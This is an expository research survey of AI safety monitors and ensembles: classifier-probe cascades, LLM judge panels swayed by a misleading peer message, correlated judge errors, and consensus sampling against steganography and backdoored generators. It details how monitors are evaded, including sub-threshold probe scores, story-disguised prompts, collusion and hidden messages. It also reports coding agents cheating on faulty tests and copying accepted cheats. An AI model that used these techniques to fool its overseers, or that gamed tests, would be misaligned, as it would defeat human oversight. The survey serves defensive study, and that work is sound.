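Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's response, and either could block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this pair by making the prompt and the response each look harmless on its own. Giving one classifier the whole exchange roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000.

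The newer system combines a classifier of this kind with a probe, a small program that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe monitors every exchange at almost no extra cost. If its score passes a threshold, the system calls the classifier and computes

0.55 × the probe's logit + 0.45 × the classifier's logit.

A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The final rule is a weighted mean of two members, but only for exchanges that the probe has escalated.

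In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 percent. The probe can raise many false alarms because the second stage clears nearly all of them. The system also used about one fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that read whole exchanges. The probe and classifier complement each other, since their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two classifiers did.

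The design gives little protection against corrupted members. If an attack keeps the probe's score below the threshold, the exchange never reaches the classifier, so one corrupted member is enough for a miss. The classifier can't cause a false alarm unless the probe escalates first. Logits also have no upper or lower limit, so one member can outweigh the other. For example, if the system flags when the combined logit is at least 0 and the probe gives a 99 percent probability of harm, a classifier probability below 0.4 percent cancels the flag. If the system instead averaged probabilities with the same weights and flagged at 0.5, the flag would remain even if the classifier returned 0.

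The case for the system therefore depends on how hard its members are to fool. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the original pair of classifiers, the expected number would be 3.7, and the chance of finding at most one would be 12 percent. The result is encouraging, but the counts are too small to show a clear improvement.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule, which Google DeepMind tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model alone decides the cases in between. A single corrupted probe can therefore cause both misses and false alarms.

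The combination worked well on ordinary errors. It sent about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower estimated error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, which suits a setting where attacks are rare. When another model rewrote prompts to hide an attack in a story, the probe alone missed 42 percent of them and Flash alone missed 21 percent. Flash cannot catch such a prompt if the probe gives it a very low score, because the prompt is then never sent to Flash. Google drew on these findings for the misuse probes it now runs in Gemini.

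OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic, such as biology, and if it does, aTorre second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harmful intent, so the first stage may be harder to fool than one that looks for attacks. But it is still a single classifier, and if it misses a dangerous topic, the second stage never examines the conversation.

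## A safety panel whose members all read the same misleading message

Some systems show every judge the same discussion, summary or message before the vote. If that text is misleading, it can corrupt most of the panel at once, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to corrupt the judges individually. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measures how much one such message damages a majority vote.

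### Six reviewers and six scripted peers

The panel had six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, and one model each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. They judged 200 items from each of six data sets. Five contain prompts, responses or dialogues labeled for harm or toxicity. For the sixth, the models judged whether everyday actions are morally acceptable.

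Each reviewer judged every item twice, first seeing only the item and then also seeing a short message with the answers of six fictional peers. The reviewers never saw one another's votes. In the main version of the message, all six peers gave the wrong label, and in a control version, all six abstained. The panel flagged an item when at least four of the six reviewers called it unsafe, so a tie let the item through.

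One benign item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six reviewers called it safe on their own, but they all called it unsafe after reading that six peers had judged it unsafe. The table gives the overall error rates in percent.

| What the reviewers saw | False alarms, average reviewer | False alarms, panel | Misses, average reviewer | Misses, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4 | 21.6 | – | – |
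| Six peers who abstained | 56.5 | 43.0 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5 | 100 | 22.1 | 7.7 |

When every member read the misleading message, the panel flagged every benign item in all six data sets. Across the 20 possible smaller panels of three reviewers, the average false alarm rate was still at least 99.6 percent.

In three of the data sets, the message changed 86 percent of verdicts to "unsafe" even on benign items that reviewers had first given a severity of 0 out of 10. Even a single peer with the wrong label, rather than a majority, raised the share of changed verdicts by about 12 percentage points.

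### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1785 he considered n voters who each choose the right one of two answers with the same probability p, independently of one another. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as n increases through the odd numbers, and it approaches 1. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a large group settles near p. If p is below one half, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely, as it does in SmoothLLM's votes over altered copies.

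Hu and Qu calculated how often at least four of six reviewers would wrongly flag a benign item if their errors were independent, using a version of the binomial formula that gives each reviewer its own false alarm rate. For reviewers who saw only the item, the formula predicts a panel false alarm rate of 8.6 percent, far below the observed 21.6 percent. The gap probably arises because some benign items look harmful to almost every model. Suppose that one benign item in five fools each reviewer 90 percent of the time, and the others 23 percent of the time. Every reviewer then has an overall rate of 36.4 percent, as in the experiment, and the panel's rate is about 22 percent. The correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0.31 in this example, close to the 0.33 that Hu and Qu measured.

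For the misleading message, the formula predicts 100 percent, which matches the observed rate. The panel failed because the message raised the individual error rates, and no extra correlation is needed to explain the result. However, the match is weak evidence that the errors were independent. The average error rate would be 87.5 percent if five reviewers flagged everything and the sixth flagged a quarter of the benign items. Every item would then get at least four votes to flag, however the errors were correlated.

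Whether the reviewers' errors count as independent also depends on what one holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't remove common causes, such as shared evidence. Holding all the common causes fixed can make the votes independent, but voters who are right more than half the time overall may then be wrong more than half the time when the evidence is misleading. Condorcet's two assumptions therefore rarely hold at the same time. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the reviewers' errors may well be independent once the message is fixed, but the message makes most of the reviewers wrong.

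*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If one item in ten comes with a message that fools most judges, even a thousand such judges will be wrong about roughly one item in ten.

The theorem doesn't explain why the panel did better than its average member when the peers abstained. The average reviewer was then wrong on 56.5 percent of benign items, so a majority vote should have made matters worse. Most of the apparent benefit of voting came from the quorum, which required four of the six reviewers to flag an item and so let ties through. If every reviewer had the average error rate and made independent errors, the panel would flag 47 percent of benign items under this rule, but 77 percent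 if ties also counted as flags.

### Why the panel rarely missed harmful items

The reviewers gave in to pressure towards "unsafe" far more often than to pressure towards "safe". In three data sets, Hu and Qu took each verdict that a reviewer gave when the peers abstained, and checked whether it changed when the peers all gave the opposite label. Verdicts switched to "unsafe" 75 percent of the time and to "safe" 17 percent of the time. The individual reviewers differed widely:

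| Reviewer | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 100% | 18.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 100% (24 cases) | 0% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | no cases | 0% |

OLMo has no cases in the first column because it had already called every item, including the benign ones, unsafe when the peers abstained. Gemma had done the same for 98.7 percent of the items. These two reviewers account for 44 percent of the cases in the second column. Without them, the rate of switching to "safe" would be 30 percent instead of 17.

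OLMo and Gemma also explain much of the gap between false alarms and misses. The panel flags an item when at least four of its six reviewers vote to flag it, so it can tolerate three wrong votes on a benign item. OLMo and Gemma cast two of those, so any two of the other four reviewers could cause a false alarm. On a harmful item, the same two reviewers cast half of the required votes, whatever the message was. The panel's low miss rate therefore depended partly on two members that hardly distinguished harmful items from benign ones.

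A different message, quoting a senior reviewer who had supposedly found the item safe, got more harmful items past individual reviewers. It reversed 99 percent of the smaller Qwen's correct "unsafe" verdicts on harmful items, 76 percent of Llama's, and about a third of Gemma's and the larger Qwen's. It reversed none of Mistral's or OLMo's. If the reviewers changed their verdicts independently at these rates, the panel would miss about 44 percent of the harmful items that all six had flagged, since three changes are enough for a miss. The small rise from 6.3 to 7.7 percent was measured with only one kind of message, and an attacker could choose another.

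### How far the result extends

The six reviewers are small by current standards, and all date from 2025 or earlier. They raised many false alarms to begin with, and just asking them again with six abstaining peers raised their average false-alarm rate by 20 points. The peers followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when real judges argue over several rounds.

Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models one at a time on up to 40 benign items from each of three data sets. The table shows how often the misleading message changed a correct "safe" verdict to "unsafe".

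| Model | BeaverTails | XSTest | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58% | 30% | 12% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, but newer models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-4.1 mini changed 13 percent of its verdicts on average. If six reviewers each changed their verdicts at that rate, independently of one another, at least four would change on the same item only about 0.4 percent of the time.

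A judge that resists context may ignore a misleading message, but it may also ignore an operator's legitimate instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing views. The reviewers in Hu and Qu's experiment mostly resisted in one direction, so a test that only pushes judges towards "safe" could make a panel look more robust than it is.

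### When the item itself misleads the judges

Judges can fail together without any message from peers, because they all read the same item. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses in different styles. A human annotator gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but four widely used safety judges did not. The researchers also altered the responses in three ways meant to mislead the judges, while leaving the harmful content in place. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses each judge missed, including the results for one of these alterations.

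| Judge | Original response | Retold as a story | Altered to mislead judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 100 |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses but the easiest to fool with the alteration, so accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to robustness.

Suppose an operator combined these four judges and required three votes to flag a response. If their errors were independent, the panel would miss 9 percent of the original harmful responses, 33 percent of those retold as stories and 94 percent of the altered ones. The three-vote rule can tolerate only one corrupted judge, and the alteration nearly disabled two. If one vote were enough to flag, the panel would miss only 3 percent of the altered responses, but it would also flag about 46 percent of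 harmless ones. These estimates are rough because each miss rate comes from 50 harmful responses and real judges' errors overlap.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to real jailbreak attempts. The responses came from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than chance. Their accuracy depended on the attack, the model under attack and the topic. Changing the threshold didn't help, since the judges' scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

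The judges look worse on these responses than they would on ordinary traffic. Another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642, and human annotators considered about 78 percent of them harmless. Any judge that shares the first judge's mistakes will do badly on such a sample. The result is therefore most relevant to two-stage filters, where the second stage receives only what the first has flagged.

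On some topics in the study, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three judges all labelled a response wrongly, the fourth was usually wrong too. Three of the four judges were right only 17 to 30 percent of the time in this situation, compared with more than 50 percent overall. If their errors had been independent, a judge's accuracy would not have depended on whether the others were wrong. The judges' average scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings.

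### Accurate models share more mistakes

Operators often choose judges from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

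This measure doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no filters, because two judges that both give the wrong verdict necessarily agree. What matters for a filter is how often they are wrong about the same item. Accurate judges are usually right together, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two independent judges with 90 percent accuracy, for example, are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of items. A standard measure therefore corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

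(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for the models' probabilities and which wrong answer they choose. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An output monitor may therefore be most lenient when its judges resemble the model they check.

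Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. On a general benchmark, each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about the safety of responses, the judges were right 71 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time.

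A low average correlation can hide a shared failure, as in the earlier example of nine judges. The same researchers simulated a biased subgroup of judges that swung the vote. As they increased the share of affected items to 20 percent, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority was wrong more often.

### Corruption that spreads between agents

The breakdown point treats the number of corrupted members as fixed before the vote. When members can see one another's work, one corrupted member may corrupt others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in teams of AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade agents to cheat by writing code just to produce the answer the faulty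 test expected.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it.

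These rates suggest how contagion could affect a panel. Suppose one of seven judges is corrupted, and each of the other six copies it independently with probability 0.34. At least four judges are then corrupted 33 percent of the time, enough to control a majority vote, which one corrupted judge could never do alone. With a copying probability of 0.94, this happens more than 99.9 percent of the time. But Vaid's agents had a reason to copy, since every honest solution failed a test. Judges may have no such incentive.

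Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents that Vaid had placed there posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12 percent. On a second problem, every agent followed the rule, so the corruption didn't persist.

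The timing of warnings within teams mattered. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 percent if it showed that the system had. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts the work.

The choice of model made a large difference, as it did in Hu and Qu's test of OpenAI models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it never copied the cheat.

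### Protecting a panel from shared causes

The simplest protection is to collect the judges' votes before they see any discussion. Hu and Qu suggest giving judges separate contexts as a safeguard, which still needs direct testing. Their first round gives a good indication of the benefit, since the panel wrongly flagged 21.6 percent of benign items before the misleading message and 100 percent after it. However, judges who vote first can't learn from accurate discussion. A system could record votes before and after discussion and send the item to a human when the two results differ. In the experiment, this would have sent 78 percent of benign items for human review, so an attacker could still overload the reviewers.

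Telling judges to ignore their peers is less reliable. Hu and Qu tried three follow-up prompts on the smaller Qwen model. The best, an instruction to think independently, restored 44 percent of the verdicts the message had changed.

Separate voting also doesn't protect the judges from a misleading item. An operator could address this by giving them different versions of the text, such as a plain summary or a list for some of them. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote ordinary responses as bullet points, no judge's miss rate changed by more than two points, so a change of format need not make judges less accurate. They didn't test whether reformatting would undo the effect of a story or a deliberate alteration. The versions would also need to come from separate rewriting models, because a single model could remove the harmful content from all of them and cause every judge to miss it.

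Mixing different kinds of judge has produced modest gains. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of the strongest models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between strong models from different companies. A mixed panel of 11 judges was right 71.3 percent of the time on the safety data set, 3.3 points more than the three strong models from different companies. On the general benchmark it was 1.8 points worse, because the small models were much less accurate. HeteroGuard's mixed panels caught more harmful responses only when they also raised more false alarms.

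Even judges that work differently can fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, from two vendors. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference labels. If the labels are part of the cause, replacing the judges would not remove the correlation.

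Diversity is hard to judge from the models' names, so an operator has to test the panel in the conditions it will face. Hu and Qu recommend measuring each reviewer's error rate when it sees only the item, when its peers abstain and when it sees a misleading message, then using these rates to calculate the panel's. The calculation worked well when the message largely determined the verdicts. For reviewers that saw only the item, it underestimated false alarms by 13 points, so the operator should also run all the judges on the same items and count how often enough of them fail together to make the panel wrong. The tests should include messages that push towards "safe" as well as "unsafe", and claims of authority as well as peer votes, because a reviewer that resists one kind of message may follow another. Mistral, for example, never followed the senior reviewer but followed its peers towards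 "unsafe" almost every time.

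## Consensus sampling: combining several models when only some are safe

All the filters described so far look for signs of harm in a prompt or response, but some harms leave no visible sign. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or paragraph (steganography) or plant a security flaw deep in a long program. For some steganographic methods, researchers have proved that no efficient test can distinguish their outputs from ordinary ones, so adding more judges doesn't help.

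*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing the models' probabilities. A language model can calculate how likely it was to produce a given text by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. A model that hides a message gives its own output a much higher probability than other models would. If several models were about equally likely to produce an output, no single model can have influenced it much.

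The ensemble members here are generators, and a corrupted member may have any probability distribution over outputs. Some set U of outputs is unsafe, but the method doesn't require knowing which outputs are in U. A model's risk, written p(U), is the probability that it produces an output in U.

Relying on agreement means giving up outputs that only one model would produce, even if they are better. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the model that produces the better outputs may also be malicious. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency approved and that turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

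### The median distribution

Suppose three models can produce four outputs, one of them unsafe.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (safe) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 (safe) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 (corrupted) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Median, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.014 |

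Picking a model at random and using its output gives the probabilities in the "mean" row, with a risk of 34 percent. The median distribution in the last row has a risk of 1.4 percent.

How well the median works depends on the overlap between the safe models. To calculate the overlap, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output, and add these up over all outputs. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. In the example it is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.70. If a majority of the models are safe and their overlap is Δ, the median distribution's risk is at most

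(the sum of the safe models' risks) / Δ.

The proof has three steps:

1. With a safe majority, the median probability of each output lies between the lowest and the highest probability that the safe models give it.
2. The highest safe probability is at most the sum of all the safe ones. The medians of the unsafe outputs therefore add up to at most the sum of the safe models' risks.
3. The lowest safe probabilities add up to Δ, so the medians of all outputs add up to at least Δ. Rescaling divides by this total, which gives the bound.

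In the example, the bound is 0.02/0.70, or about 2.9 percent.

Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution in general. The proof also fails without a safe majority, and the operator can't calculate the bound without knowing which models are safe.

### The algorithm

Consensus sampling avoids these problems by sometimes abstaining. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

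1. A randomly chosen model proposes an output.
2. All n models calculate their probabilities for that output.
3. The algorithm accepts the output with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all n.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

With s = 2 in the example, the algorithm accepts output A half the time, because the two smallest probabilities average 0.15 and all three average 0.30. It accepts the unsafe output 2.9 percent of the time (0.01/0.34). Each attempt has a 35.5 percent chance of delivering any output and a 1 percent chance of delivering the unsafe one.

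The main theorem limits the risk to at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Each attempt proposes an output with probability equal to the mean of the probabilities that the n models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this mean, so the attempt delivers the output with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of those probabilities. That is at most the mean over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that one attempt has at most the average risk of the s safest models, so R attempts have at most R times that risk.

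This bound doesn't depend on the corrupted models' probabilities or on the overlap, but it is useful only if the safe models' risk is far below 1/R.

Consensus sampling grew out of work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, divide the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and make each output's probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If each model reproduces its own memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave alike, the combined model never reproduces either text. This rule corresponds to consensus sampling with two models, s = 1 and no limit on attempts. The combined model's chance of copying a work is at most that of the model that was not trained on the work, divided by the overlap between the two models.

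Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule can abstain less often than theirs without having a higher worst-case risk, where the worst case is over every set of s models that might be the safe ones. Another rule can do better for the set that is actually safe. In the example, 2.8 percent of the outputs that consensus sampling delivers are unsafe, compared with 1.4 percent for the median distribution.

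### Separate breakdown points for safety and availability

Consensus sampling can fail by producing unsafe outputs too often or by abstaining too often, and these failures require different numbers of corrupted models.

The safety bound holds as long as at least s of the n models are safe, so it tolerates up to n − s corrupted models, even if they are a majority. With one more, the bound can fail badly, because if all n − s + 1 corrupted models assign probability 1 to the same unsafe output, each attempt returns it with probability 1/s.

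If s is less than n, an adversary who corrupts s models can force the algorithm to abstain by making each one put all its probability on a different output that no other model produces. Every possible output then has zero probability under at least s models, so the algorithm never accepts anything. With at most s − 1 corrupted models, the s smallest probabilities always include at least one from a sound model, so each attempt succeeds with probability at least Δ/s, where Δ is now the overlap among all the sound models.

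For seven models, this gives:

| Assumed number of safe models, s | Corrupted models tolerated by the safety bound | Corrupted models tolerated before forced abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |

The breakdown points are (n − s + 1)/n for safety and s/n for availability, so safety tolerates n − s corrupted models and availability tolerates s − 1. These tolerances add up to n − 1, as the tolerances for misses and false alarms do in a quorum vote. Guaranteeing both safety and availability therefore requires a majority of the models to be sound, which matches the one-half limit for the median.

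Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models, two of which are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.2/2 = 0.1, so with R attempts the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R.

| Attempts allowed, R | Chance of abstaining, at most | Risk relative to the safe models' average, by the theorem | Risk when the overlap is known to be 0.2 |
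|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 5 times | 4.1 times |
| 10 | 35% | 10 times | 6.5 times |
| 20 | 12% | 20 times | 8.8 times |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50 times | 9.9 times |

The last column is lower because, as in Repeated Checking with Regeneration, later attempts happen only if earlier ones fail. The risk therefore levels off, here at 10 times the safe models' average. An operator who doesn't know the overlap can rely only on the theorem's figure.

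### Hidden messages in bits and images

The theorem also limits how much secret information a corrupted model can pass on. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves as if the safe models produced R outputs and the corrupted models could at most influence which output it delivers or whether it abstains. A choice among these R + 1 possibilities conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 4.4 bits when R = 20.

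The first test used strings of 64 random bits. One safe source produced ones and zeros equally often, the other produced slightly more ones, and an unsafe source fixed some of the bits to a secret. If both safe sources were perfectly even, the unsafe share of delivered strings after many attempts would be 2/(2ᵇ + 1) for a secret of b bits. This is 67 percent for one bit and 0.8 percent for eight. Picking a source at random would give 34 percent for eight bits. A one-bit secret turns up by chance in half of all strings, so the algorithm has little to suppress. The measured curves followed the same pattern.

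In the second experiment, the image model Janus-Pro-7B generated images for 30 prompts. One of three sources hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in every image, and a decoder could recover the number each time.

| Method | Abstained | Delivered a picture with the hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
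| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

The results for 30 prompts fit the theory's predicted abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent. But both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect. The experiment therefore did not test whether independently developed models overlap enough.

### Why long outputs are difficult

Small differences between models add up over a long text. Suppose a text involves a series of independent choices between two equally good words. One safe model picks the first word 55 percent of the time, and another picks it 45 percent of the time. Their overlap is 90 percent for a single choice, 76 percent for ten, 32 percent for a hundred and about 0.15 percent for a thousand. With a thousand choices, one corrupted model and s = 2, it could take about 2,800 attempts to reduce the abstention rate to 12 percent.

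Real models may do somewhat better, because a model tends to continue a text in the style it began in, even if the model would not have chosen that style. But Vyas, Kakade and Barak found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work best for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer answers, they suggest having large models give hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final text. The small model would then mostly determine the probability of each output, whichever large model gave the hint.

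A second limit is that at least s of the n models must be safe on the prompt in question. To get past consensus sampling with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than n − s models. But some jailbreaks work on many models at once. They can leave fewer than s models safe, and then the guarantee is no longer useful.

The guarantee also applies to only one response at a time. A model that can leak 4.4 bits per response could in principle leak the 67 bits of the credit card number in 16 responses. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that leaks can accumulate this way under the copyright guarantee, so a model can satisfy it on every prompt and still let a user recover training data word for word through a fixed series of prompts. The risk of an unsafe output also grows with the number of responses.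 If the safe models' average risk is one in a million and R = 20, the theorem allows up to a 20 percent chance of at least one unsafe output in 10,000 responses.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. A system that answers questions about mathematics or medicine has to return an answer, and corrupted models can make abstentions more frequent. The paper proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an output.

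The new method runs the same R attempts. If all of them fail, it enters a "trace phase" and chooses among the rejected outputs. It shortlists the s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all R if R is smaller than s. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the models gave it. It then delivers the output with the highest total.

If each attempt succeeds with probability Z, the method reaches the trace phase with probability (1 − Z)^R. Write ρ for the chance that the trace phase then delivers an unsafe output. The paper's bound on the risk is

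R × (the safe models' average risk) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ.

For a fixed Z, the second term shrinks exponentially as R grows, which is why the paper calls it negligible, but it can be large when R is small. With R = 1, the trace phase has only one rejected output to choose from, so it delivers that one. The method therefore always delivers the first proposal, which is the same as picking a model at random.

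The next table applies both methods to the example with four outputs, where the safe models' risk is 1 percent. (It counts repeated proposals of the same output separately.)

| Attempts, R | Consensus sampling: abstains | Consensus sampling: unsafe | Reliable Consensus Sampling: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 1.0% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 41.6% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
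| 10 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

By ten attempts the extra risk has almost disappeared, but by then consensus sampling hardly ever abstains. The new method makes the most difference when consensus sampling would often abstain, which is also when the extra risk is highest.

With less overlap, the extra term shrinks more slowly as attempts are added. At Z = 0.1, the chance of reaching the trace phase falls below one in a million only after 132 attempts. The paper's definition of safety allows a risk of up to n times the safe models' average, and its proof stays within that limit by keeping R at or below n. A panel of seven models could then make at most seven attempts and, at the same Z, would reach the trace phase 48 percent of the time.

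If the models don't overlap, every request ends in the trace phase. All the acceptance probabilities are zero, so the shortlist is arbitrary. With three models and at least two attempts, a random shortlist of two includes an output from the corrupted model 56 percent of the time. If that model puts all its probability on one output, that output has the highest total and is selected. This is worse than picking a model at random, which would be unsafe a third of the time.

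No change to the trace phase could fully solve this. Kalai and colleagues prove that a rule that never abstains can't guarantee a risk below 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, whichever ones those are. When Z is zero, it can't guarantee any multiple of that average.

### Does collusion defeat the original method?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also argues that colluding models can undermine consensus sampling. If they give a safe output a very low probability, the algorithm accepts that output less often but accepts unsafe outputs as often as before. The calculation is right, but it doesn't contradict the original theorem, which already covers corrupted models that behave this way.

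Collusion mainly reduces how often the algorithm delivers an output. In the example, suppose the third model were sound and gave the four outputs probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.09 and 0.01. Each attempt would deliver some output 85 percent of the time, including the unsafe output 1 percent of the time. Corrupting the third model lowers the chance of delivering any output to 35.5 percent and leaves the chance of delivering the unsafe one at 1 percent. The unsafe share of delivered outputs rises from 1.2 to 2.8 percent because the algorithm delivers fewer safe ones. With several attempts, the overall risk also rises somewhat, since each rejection leads to another attempt, but it never exceeds R times the safe models' average risk.

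The paper's experiments used output probabilities from three Qwen models as the safe distributions and altered versions of these as the corrupted ones. The researchers repeated each experiment 8,000 times. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs in which a safe model wrote the delivered response. The table also shows the remaining percentage, which is the corrupted models' share.

| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model | Corrupted model | Abstained | Reliable Consensus Sampling: safe model | Corrupted model |
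|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted minority | 20.39 | 7.82 | 71.79 | 82.88 | 17.12 |
| Half corrupted | 15.83 | 11.65 | 72.52 | 81.49 | 18.51 |
| Collusion | 1.45 | 15.60 | 82.95 | 67.90 | 32.10 |

The paper reports that Reliable Consensus Sampling is much safer than consensus sampling, but most of the gain comes from counting abstentions as failures. Reliable Consensus Sampling delivered a corrupted model's response about twice as often as consensus sampling did, both with a corrupted minority and under collusion. It looks better when only delivered responses are counted. Under collusion, a safe model wrote 68 percent of its delivered responses, compared with 9 percent for consensus sampling.

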